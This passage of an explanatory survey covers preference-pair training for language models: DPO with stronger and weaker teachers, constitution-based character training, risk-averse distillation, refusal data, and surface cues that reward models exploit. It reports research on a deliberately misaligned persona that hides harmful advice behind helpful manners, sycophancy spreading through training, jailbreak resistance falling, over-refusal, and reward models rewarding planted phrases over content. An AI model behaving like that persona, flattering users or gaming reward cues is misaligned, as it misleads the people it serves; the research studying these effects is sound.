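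$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

where $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three directions that are perpendicular to the ideal one, which represent their errors. The first term is the useful signal. The second is harmful when the chosen teacher shares the student's errors more than the rejected teacher does.

In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so unrelated errors nearly cancel. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would help once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. But language models trained on similar text may have related errors. The subtraction cancels mistakes that both teachers make, but not a habit found only in the stronger teacher.

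### Matching Tülu 3 without a judge

To test the idea at a realistic scale, Geng and colleagues simplified the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3's developers had collected responses to about 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the responses for about $10,000, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one.

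Geng and colleagues removed duplicate prompts but otherwise kept the same prompts and starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had only had supervised training. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen response and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct every rejected one. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

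| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original data means little, because Geng and colleagues picked the best of five random seeds, and the Tülu 3 developers had also picked their best run. The more important result is that the two datasets perform similarly. Over a third of the improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers, but the datasets also match on the other ten benchmarks, where both raised the average by about 4.3 points. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original preference data.

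Labelling the pairs by model size was fairly accurate. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's response in 80.5% of pairs, which would correspond to a separation of about 1.2 if GPT-4o were always right. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's choices gave an average of 62.9, no better than labelling by model size.

Those labels are reliable only if the larger model is better at what the developer cares about. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the Qwen 3B model averaged 57.6 and the 1.5B model 71.1. Training on 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered Tülu-3-8B-SFT's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible, but Geng and colleagues suspect that the chosen responses tended to be worse than the rejected ones on this attribute. A negative prompt lets the developer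 target harmfulness directly, whereas the differences between two models' responses depend on how the models happen to differ.

### Gap size and the weight on easy pairs

Geng and colleagues next built 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Performance after training rose with the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

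Improving the chosen responses added little once they came from a model about as good as the one being trained, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Responses from the much weaker 1.5B model gave smaller gains than expected from the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. With supervised training, however, results kept improving as the responses got better, but imitating the 72B model still helped less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model.

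The 72B-over-32B and 72B-over-14B pairings made the model worse. During training on either pairing, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good answers.

One reason for the plateau could be the way DPO weights its pairs. Let the log-ratio margin $m$ be the chosen response's log-ratio in the DPO loss minus the rejected one's, so that the loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model does not change, so the gradient is

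$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, and $\sigma(-\beta m) = 1/(1 + e^{\beta m})$ is the pair's weight. Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.50, whether its responses are nearly identical or very different. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 20 and to 0.007 at 50.

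A margin of 20 is small for long responses. If each has 200 tokens, training only needs to raise the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.05 on average and lower that of each rejected token by the same amount. Easy pairs tend to reach this margin first, because the features that distinguish their responses are shared with many other pairs, so updates on those pairs raise their margins too. They then contribute almost nothing to training. Hard and mislabelled pairs keep their weight, so late in training a few wrong labels can outweigh many correct ones that the model has already learned.

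The speed of this decline depends on the version of DPO. Geng and colleagues divided each response's log-ratio by its length and set $\beta$ to 5 or 10. The last column shows the result when both responses have 700 tokens, which is close to the average in their data.

| Log-ratio margin | Weight in plain DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight in length-normalised DPO, $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
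| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.41 |
| 280 | about 0 | 0.12 |

Pairs therefore keep contributing to training for much longer in their setup, so the shrinking weight is a less certain explanation for the plateau at 0.55 than it would be for plain DPO.

Pairs with a large gap can still be useful in small numbers. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) applied DPO to reasoning models and found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on the full set of 16,500. This would be expected if models learn quickly from easy pairs and then stop learning from them.

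### Whether the quality of the chosen response matters more

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They used a reward model to score several responses to each prompt, then sorted the responses into five tiers from best to worst. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The model scored 12.7 before training.

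| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst quality added 2.9. Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Yu Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when they held the gap roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when they held the chosen responses constant.

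The two groups agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that making the rejected response even worse eventually stops helping. If the smallest gaps in the second group's data were already past that point, Geng and colleagues would also expect little benefit from widening them. Both groups would expect smaller gains if the low-tier chosen responses were well below the starting model's own level.

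The two studies do disagree about chosen responses that are better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues saw the benefit level off, whereas Yu Pan and colleagues saw scores rise all the way to the best tier. The benchmarks may explain part of the difference. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, all seven datasets in the table gave scores between 78.6 and 80.8, so an average over many such tests would show a much flatter curve than AlpacaEval 2 does. The studies also obtained their chosen responses differently. In one, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, which adds a judgment of individual answers that is missing in the other, where a stronger model wrote every chosen response.

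Yu Pan and colleagues also argue from theory that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent samples from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference model, this is $\pi_w$, so the trained model writes exactly like the chosen responses. They consider it unreasonable to expect a model to do much better.

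But the formula allows it in other cases. Suppose that the number of bold sections is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 3 in the chosen responses, 2 in the rejected ones and 5.9 in the reference model's. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ then keeps growing with the number of sections. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula puts the trained model's average at 15.9, far above anything in the data. These numbers are invented and don't model the real experiment, where every count was exact, but they show why preferring three sections to two can produce many more than three.

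The formula also shows that DPO acts as though the reward were $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. When a positive and a negative prompt produce the pair, this reward is the log-ratio score from DLMA, so plain DPO on enough such pairs would optimise that score without computing it. When a stronger and a weaker model produce the pair, the reward is high for any text that the stronger model is more likely to produce than the weaker one, for whatever reason.

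In another of the paper's theorems, the probability of a good response does not change if the response never appears in a pair. This appears to rule out learning beyond the data, but the theorem treats each response as separate from the others. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, which is how the model in the bold-section experiment could learn to write 81 sections from examples with two or three.

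Yu Pan and colleagues also tested DPO with high-quality chosen responses and rejected responses from the model in training. It scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 as supervised training on the chosen responses (37.6 and 35.8). In Geng and colleagues' second experiment, the chosen responses were the model's own and the rejected ones were weaker, and there supervised training hurt while DPO helped. Together, the results suggest that imitation accounts for most of the gain when the chosen responses are better than the model's own, and that otherwise the model needs the rejected responses to improve.

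### When the rejected response dominates

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) examines a risk of learning from the rejected response, which is that the chosen response can become less likely too. The DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so a model can lower it by making the rejected response much less likely, even if both probabilities fall.

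For example, suppose the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1, and all other responses share the remaining 0.5. If training doubles the chosen response to 0.8 and leaves the rejected one alone, the margin is $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If training instead halves the chosen response to 0.2 and cuts the rejected one to 0.001, the margin is about 3.9. The second outcome has the lower loss, although the model now writes something other than these two responses 80% of the time. The pair contains no information about whether those other responses are good.

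Cho and colleagues observed this in a toy task with four possible responses to each of four prompts. They also trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes through 1% of an UltraFeedback dataset. Under DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, and the rejected one fell faster. Ordinary training repeats data far less. Geng and colleagues, for example, made a single pass, and they mention falling probabilities only for the two pairings that made the model worse.

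To prevent the problem, Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the current and reference models' probabilities. With an equal mixture, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero can add at most $\log 2$ to the margin, so any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, their method raised the 0.5B model's score from 25.25 with DPO to 27.15, and a 7B model's from 72.73 to 74.28. They ran each configuration once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

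DPO still helped in these tests. Ordinary DPO raised the 0.5B model's score by about two points, from 23.03 after supervised training. These findings fit with those of Geng and colleagues: a model can learn something useful from a rejected response, but the response doesn't specify where the lost probability should go.

### Olmo 3 and a failed repetition

At least one major open model used pairs of this kind. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its model family, describes Dolci Think DPO, a preference dataset for the family's reasoning models. The developers had completions that no longer improved the model through supervised training. Following Geng and colleagues, they paired these with worse responses, whose quality they deliberately lowered to widen the gap. They credit this stage with improvements that supervised training alone could not provide.

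In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report much worse results. They started with the preference dataset for a small Olmo 2 model, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them, and regenerated every response with a single pair of models. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. They also trained six other models on data where Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Three got worse, and the other three gained little or nothing compared with the original data.

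This is hard to reconcile with the five-point gain on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, but differences between the experiments could matter. The trained model was much smaller than OLMo-2-7B-SFT, and some pairs, such as Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B, came from two models that were both far stronger than it. Geng and colleagues saw DPO do harm in a similar situation.

Curci and colleagues have a different explanation. If the same two models write every pair, any trait that distinguishes their responses predicts the label, so DPO can teach that trait instead of quality. During training, the models correctly ranked about 27% more of the single-pair data than of the original data, yet did worse on the benchmarks. Unwanted behaviour might spread the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a tendency to agree with the user. Its tests include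 Tülu-3-8B-SFT trained on pairs in which Qwen3-32B's response is preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's.

Curci and colleagues tried to weaken such habits without adding a judge by drawing responses from nine models, ranked in three tiers by their benchmark scores. Compared with using single pairs of models, this increased the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B. It helped Qwen1.5-4B slightly and did not help Mistral-7B. The gains remained well below those from the original data, which used a judge.

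## Pairing a prompted model with its ordinary behaviour

A developer who wants a model to show some trait can use the model's ordinary answers as the rejected responses. If the ordinary answer to a request lacks the trait, it can be paired with a chosen response written under the positive prompt. The developer then doesn't have to write a negative prompt asking for the opposite trait, and the rejected response is something the model would really say to a user.

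Pairing prompted answers with ordinary ones usually reduces the separation in average quality. Suppose the positive prompt raises average quality by 1 unit above the ordinary answers and the negative prompt lowers it by 2. In Yang and colleagues' statistical model, replacing the negative prompt with a neutral one then cuts the separation from 3 to 1 and the label accuracy from 98% to 76%. If the model already shows the desired behaviour without the positive prompt, the separation is zero and the labels are random. This pairing therefore suits traits that a model doesn't show by default.

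### Training a character

This method is well suited to shaping a model's personality. AI companies use character training to give an assistant traits such as curiosity or open-mindedness, but they have not published full details of their methods. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) describes the first open implementation.

Their version starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous assistant includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They wrote constitutions for eleven personas, including pleasant ones (loving, poetic), unpleasant ones (sycophantic, over-apologetic) and a deliberately misaligned one that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner. They trained three students on each persona, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

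A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen responses. The constitution is in its system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. Its reasoning starts with a prewritten sentence about wanting to act on the traits in the constitution. The student model answers the same requests without the constitution, and those answers become the rejected responses. Some requests come from LIMA, a general collection. Others are written to bring out the traits, and using them greatly reduced the number of examples needed.

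Maiya and colleagues then delete the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning, so the student learns to show the character in response to the request alone. Context distillation has the same aim, but here each good answer is paired with a worse one. No judge checks the pairs. This seems safe for sarcasm, which an ordinary assistant rarely shows, but less safe for the loving persona, because an ordinary assistant is already fairly kind.

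Training uses DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and two extra loss terms. One penalises drift from the reference model at every token. The other is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.1. Maiya and colleagues added the supervised term to improve generalisation, and it also helps keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, which can happen with plain DPO.

The second stage uses supervised fine-tuning, so it has no rejected responses. The student, now partly in character, answers each of ten reflective requests 1,000 times, including a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The constitution is in its system prompt while it writes, but not in the training data. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts teaches the student details that aren't in the constitution. For example, one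 nonchalant Llama model wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

### Measuring the change

A model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to how people perceive it, so Maiya and colleagues measured the model's choices instead. They gave a model two traits, drawn at random from about 150 single words such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and asked it to adopt one without saying which, then answer an ordinary user's request. A judge guessed from the answer which trait it had chosen. They calculated Elo scores from 25,000 such choices. In this rating system, which is also used in chess, a trait gains points whenever the model picks it over another.

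The loving persona and the "flourishing" persona, which puts the good of humanity first, both moved the model away from traits such as arrogance, while the misaligned persona did roughly the reverse. The constitutions describe only desired behaviour, so Maiya and colleagues take the fall in opposing traits as a sign that the model learned the spirit of the constitutions. However, Elo scores are relative, so some traits must fall when others rise. The result is informative because the traits that fell were the opposites of those in the constitution.

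The three students also became more alike. The average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

### Robustness, coherence and realism

Training a character into a model has little advantage over prompting if the character disappears when a user objects to it. Maiya and colleagues therefore added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 requests and trained a classifier to recognise which of the eleven personas had written each answer. Models that had only a system prompt often reverted to the tone of a generic assistant. Activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations towards a trait while it generates text, preserved the personas well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained models' personas were the most recognisable on average, and were more recognisable after the second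 stage of training than after the first.

This result combines two kinds of instruction. Some ask the model to answer in the way that feels most like itself, and a trained model that stays sarcastic in response has evidently acquired a new default. Others explicitly ask for a neutral style, and a model that stays sarcastic in response to those is failing to follow the instruction.

In another test, the untrained model answered a request in its usual voice and the user said "Tell me more". The trained model then had to continue in character despite that earlier answer. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score on these follow-ups, where 1 is perfect and random guessing among eleven personas would score about 0.09. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than an alternative's.

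| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after the first stage | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than first stage alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Only the comparison between Gemma and its prompted version is close to a tie, at about one standard error above 50%. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, also the teacher. It might favour text that resembles its own, which would give the trained students an advantage over the prompted ones. This is less of a concern for the last row, because both versions were trained on GLM's answers. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend checks with human raters and other judges.

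The evidence on realism is anecdotal, with one example from each of two different models. Both responded to a user who said they had had enough of their husband. In earlier work, a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code suggested hiring a hitman. The misaligned Llama asked sympathetic questions that undermined the marriage, which is a more believable kind of malicious response.

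The models mostly kept their general ability. The large losses came from the misaligned persona, whose constitution is written to elicit subtly misleading information. With that persona, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.4 to 53.9. Some harmless personas also lowered scores. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing constitution and to 47.4 with the loving one, drops of about four standard errors.

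### The teacher's own style

GLM wrote every chosen response and the student wrote every rejected one, so the constitution isn't the only difference between them. If $T$ is the teacher, $S$ the student and $c$ the constitution, the reward implicit in DPO, $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, has two parts:

$$\log \frac{T(y \mid c, x)}{S(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{T(y \mid c, x)}{T(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{T(y \mid x)}{S(y \mid x)}$$

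The chosen and rejected responses differ for two reasons. The constitution changes how the teacher responds, and the two models also respond differently to an ordinary request. The second difference includes the phrases GLM uses most, its formatting and its usual length. DPO rewards both differences. Curci and colleagues suspected the same problem when a single pair of models wrote a whole dataset.

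The contrast between the loving and misaligned personas can't come from GLM's style alone, because GLM taught both. The rise in agreement from 0.44 to 0.87 is harder to interpret, because all three students learned from GLM and might have converged somewhat even if it had answered without a constitution. Training them on such answers would show how much they converge, but the main experiments don't include that control.

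Using the student as its own teacher would remove the second part of the reward. It would also remove any benefit from a more capable teacher, and it would require a student that can act out the constitution when prompted.

### Refusals by people and by the model

Bilibili, a Chinese video company, made a similar choice when it trained its small language model, Index-1.9B, to refuse dangerous requests. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare chosen responses written by people with ones the model generated when a system prompt told it to refuse. The rejected response was the model's answer after supervised fine-tuning.

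They report that training on human refusals made the model refuse too often and forget earlier abilities, while training on the model's own refusals did neither. They attribute this to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. A perplexity of 50 means that the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 50 on (geometric) average, and a perplexity of 3 means 1 in 3. Human refusals had high perplexity, so training on them pushed the model towards text it would hardly ever write.

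The arithmetic of training fits this account. An update that raises the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ raises that token's raw score in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.98 for a token with a probability of 1 in 50 and 0.67 for one with a probability of 1 in 3. Training on unlikely text therefore changes the model more, including in ways unrelated to refusing.

The two kinds of refusal also differ in content. In the report's example, a user asks how to make a computer virus. The person's refusal apologises, says it can't answer for now and invites another question, so it would fit any request. The model's refusal explains what viruses do, mentions that spreading them is illegal and suggests ways to protect a computer. Little in the generic refusal ties it to dangerous requests, so a model that learns to prefer it may also use it for harmless ones. The generic wording could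 therefore account for the excessive refusals even if perplexity played no part. Testing human refusals that address the specific request would separate the two explanations.

Li and colleagues give no figures for these outcomes. They do report that the final model, trained on more than 100,000 pairs of several kinds, scored 2.32 out of 3 on an in-house test, compared with 2.30 before DPO. That is consistent with their claim that the model's own refusals did little damage, but they give no matching score for human refusals.

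### Distilling a prompted copy

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the student as its own teacher and have no rejected responses. Their goal of training risk-averse agents comes from a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. A misaligned AI agent that dislikes risk might choose a modest, certain payment for cooperating over a gamble on rebelling, so people could afford to make deals with it.

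The agent should be averse to risk by a set amount. Its utility for gaining $x$ dollars is $-e^{-0.01x}$, which makes an even chance of \$100 worth about as much as a certain \$38. It should therefore take a sure \$40 over that bet, but a 75% chance of \$600 over a sure \$5. The constitution states this formula along with more general traits. Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions of the constitution, varying the style, the number of worked examples and whether it listed points on the utility curve.

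The student answers open-ended dilemmas about money, careers, research budgets and similar subjects, without the constitution. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution in its system prompt, writes nothing. It only supplies the probability of each token that the student wrote. The training signal for one token is

$$\hat r_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$$

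and the gradient of the loss, averaged over tokens, is $\hat r_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Suppose the student gives the word "gamble" a probability of 0.30 at some point and the teacher gives it 0.05. Then $\hat r_t$ is about 1.8, and training makes the word less likely. If the student gives "secure" 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.40, $\hat r_t$ is about −1.4 and the word becomes more likely.

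The average of $\hat r_t$ over the student's own text is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from student to teacher. The original form of context distillation used the divergence in the other direction and computed it on existing text, whereas here the student gets feedback on its own mistakes.

The method still contrasts a positive prompt with a neutral one. At the first step, student and teacher are the same model, so $-\hat r_t$ is one token's contribution to DLMA's log-ratio score, with the neutral prompt in place of the negative one. Training discourages individual tokens in the student's ordinary answers without rejecting any answer as a whole. The signal weakens as the student's predictions get closer to the teacher's.

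Dhoot and colleagues compared their students with three baselines, using recipes that Kristina Zhang and colleagues had developed for the same benchmark of choices between gambles. All three trained on the benchmark's own low-stakes questions, whereas the distilled students never saw its format:

- Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 worked answers.
- Tie-training replaced 300 of those with questions that had two or three equally good options.
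- DPO used 600 pairs, each preferring the risk-averse answer to the answer of an agent that cares only about expected value.

The table shows how often each model chose the option with the highest utility, averaged over questions with medium, high and astronomical stakes. The teacher's score is for the constitution that produced the best student.

| Model | Untrained | Prompted teacher | Best of 12 students | Average student | Supervised | Tie-training | DPO |
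|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 84.6% | 53.7% | 48.7% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 77.2% | 65.6% | 59.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 85.8% | 39.3% | 32.2% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 68.6% | 47.3% | 88.6% | 13.0% |

The best students matched their teachers on the Gemma models but fell far short of them on the Qwen models, although the prompted teachers did equally well on both. Each baseline was a single run, so the average student is a fairer comparison than the best one. The average student beat every baseline only on Gemma-4-12B.

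The Qwen results were poor even though the students matched their teachers closely during training. At the last step, the Qwen3.8-27B students diverged from their teachers by only 0.011 to 0.016 per token, less than the Gemma students did (0.021 to 0.036). The Qwen students had learned to answer the open-ended dilemmas much as the teacher would, but this didn't carry over to menus of numerical gambles.

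The ranking reversed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by putting the choice inside a longer document or describing the odds in words. The best Qwen students averaged 89.5% and 95.0% over four such changes, while none of their baselines averaged above 57%. On Gemma, at least one baseline did better than the student. In the original benchmark, unlike the reformatted tests, models were told to think briefly and return only a label. This conflicts with the constitution, which calls for a written calculation, and may have held the Qwen students back.

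Distillation can also make a student overshoot its teacher, at least on requests unlike those in training. On 64 questions where taking the favourable gamble was correct, the Gemma-4-31B student declined every gamble, while its prompted teacher took them all. When the student had to divide a budget, it never put anything into the gamble, and it usually answered in two tokens.

Because the student and teacher share the same weights, the student can't pick up another model's style. Distillation could still change behaviour regardless of what the constitution contained, so Dhoot and colleagues tested an unrelated persona, the keeper of a small-town mineral collection. It raised Gemma-4-12B's score from 9.7% to 22.2%, far less than the risk-averse constitutions did. The risk-averse constitutions also increased the preference for smaller, immediate rewards on all four models, from 33% to between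 68% and 78% on Qwen3.8-27B. The mineral keeper raised it to 53%, so part of that increase had nothing to do with risk.

### What a rejected response adds

Rejected responses may still be useful despite DPO's weak results in the table. The DPO runs had fewer examples than the supervised ones, and their text came from demonstrations rather than from the model being trained. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO was more accurate overall than supervised fine-tuning at giving models a chosen attitude to risk, with a marked advantage on the same type of utility function.

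Suppose a prompted copy of the model writes the chosen responses and the model itself writes the rejected ones. By the formula for DPO's ideal result, the prompted copy is DPO's target, as it is for distillation, only if $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ puts the target beyond the prompted copy. If caution is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and averages 0 in ordinary answers and 1 in prompted ones, the target average is 1 for distillation and 10 for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. If the rejected responses instead came from a negative prompt and averaged −1, the gap would double and DPO's target would move to 20. Real training stops well before such values, and the extra loss terms that Maiya and colleagues use limit it further.

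Going beyond the prompted model can help. DLMA, which used negative prompts, produced models that GPT-4 clearly preferred to the prompted original. The best of twelve distilled students on Gemma-4-31B led its teacher by only 2.7 points, about one and a half standard errors. But going further helps only when more of the attribute is better, which may often be true of harmlessness. An agent with ten times the intended risk aversion would turn down good bets, so a method that targets the prompted model is safer for a calibrated trait like this one.

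Training a model away from rejected text can also help. CRPO's search agents did slightly better when training pushed them away from some of the teacher's predictions than when it ignored those predictions. This doesn't show that a separate negative prompt is necessary, because ordinary answers can serve as the rejected text. Settling that question would require training the same model on the same chosen responses under three conditions, with a negatively prompted answer, an ordinary answer or no answer as the rejected alternative. None of the three character and refusal studies makes this comparison.

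Until someone runs that comparison, the model's default behaviour is the best guide to whether a negative prompt is needed. Ordinary answers are enough as the rejected responses when training for sarcasm or an unusual attitude to risk, because the untrained model rarely shows either. But if the model already refuses most dangerous requests, its prompted and ordinary answers would both be refusals, and a negative prompt may be the only way to get a clearly worse response.

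## Differences in style that the training picks up by mistake

A prompt that asks for a harmless response can also change the response's length, tone and opening words. Refusals often begin with an apology and end after a sentence or two, so a model told to be harmless may write that way even when a harmless response doesn't require it. Features like these are called surface cues, meaning that they separate the two responses in a pair but aren't the attribute the developer wants to teach. Wording the two prompts alike, as RLCD's rule requires, removes some surface cues, but not those that come with the words "harmless" and "harmful" themselves.

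Training then makes the reward model rely on whichever difference predicts the labels best. Suppose that in every pair one response follows the principle and the other violates it, and that one of the two opens with an apology. The positive prompt produces the response that follows the principle in 70% of pairs and the response with the apology in 95%, and the two features vary independently. If the reward model gives $a$ points for following the principle and $b$ points for apologising, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at

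$$a = \log\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85, \qquad b = \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$$

An apology then raises the reward about three and a half times as much as following the principle does. Given a polite response that violates the principle and a blunt one that follows it, the reward model assigns an 89% probability that the polite one is better.

The reward model also learns the apology first. At the start of training, the gradient on each feature's weight is proportional to how much more often the feature appears on the chosen side, which is 90 percentage points for the apology and 40 for the principle. Once the apology has its full weight, the reward model predicts most labels confidently, and the gradient on the principle's weight drops to about a fifth of its initial value. Scoring apologies alone gives an average loss of 0.199, and adding the principle lowers it only to 0.183.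 The imbalance is probably worse in real text, because an apology is a word or two in a fixed place, while recognising a violation requires understanding the whole response.

### Planted phrases and amplified habits

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yupei Yang, Lin Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this example. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in Anthropic's human-labelled pairs, so when only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared at random in 30% of responses, so it no longer predicted which response was chosen.

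An ordinary reward model trained on the altered data was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 70.6% for one trained on the original data. If it had always chosen the response with the phrase when only one had it, and judged the remaining pairs as well as before, its accuracy would have been about 62%. The phrase therefore seems to have overridden the content almost completely. The language model that training started from had already learned to use the phrase, which may have strengthened the effect. *RRM* (2024) describes a test in which adding the same phrase to only 10% of chosen responses still made an ordinary reward model easier to mislead.

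Reward models can also exaggerate stylistic preferences that nobody deliberately put in the training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on a large public collection of preference data. When only one response in a training pair used jargon, it was labelled as the better response 54.4% of the time, a slight imbalance. The researchers then had a language model add jargon to answers while changing as little else as possible. In more than half of these new pairs, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of three human raters. Across five features, including length and vagueness, having more of a feature correlated at 0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with human choices.

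Lists are a less clear case, because people may want them. The training labels favoured the response with a list 65.5% of the time, and the models tested preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but human raters largely agreed with the models.

### What RLCD's models picked up

The same ambiguity affects RLCD's results. Yang and colleagues cut references to politeness from their tags because the trained model began most responses with stock phrases such as "Thank you" and "Sorry". They concede that these openings make a response slightly more harmless, but the model earned the reward without improving the rest of the response.

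Tags about harm alone led to off-topic replies. This is a more serious fault, but it didn't come from a surface cue, because the reward model had learned the attribute that the tags named.

Length and repetition are harder to classify. The table shows the average length of the trained models' responses in tokens and, as a measure of variety, how many of the words and three-word sequences in a 10,000-word sample were distinct. The sample uses at most the first 20 words of each response, so it mostly reflects how responses begin.

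| Model | Source of training responses | Length, helpfulness | Length, harmlessness | Distinct words, harmlessness | Distinct three-word sequences, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | – | 79.1 | 67.5 | 22.9% | 94.7% |
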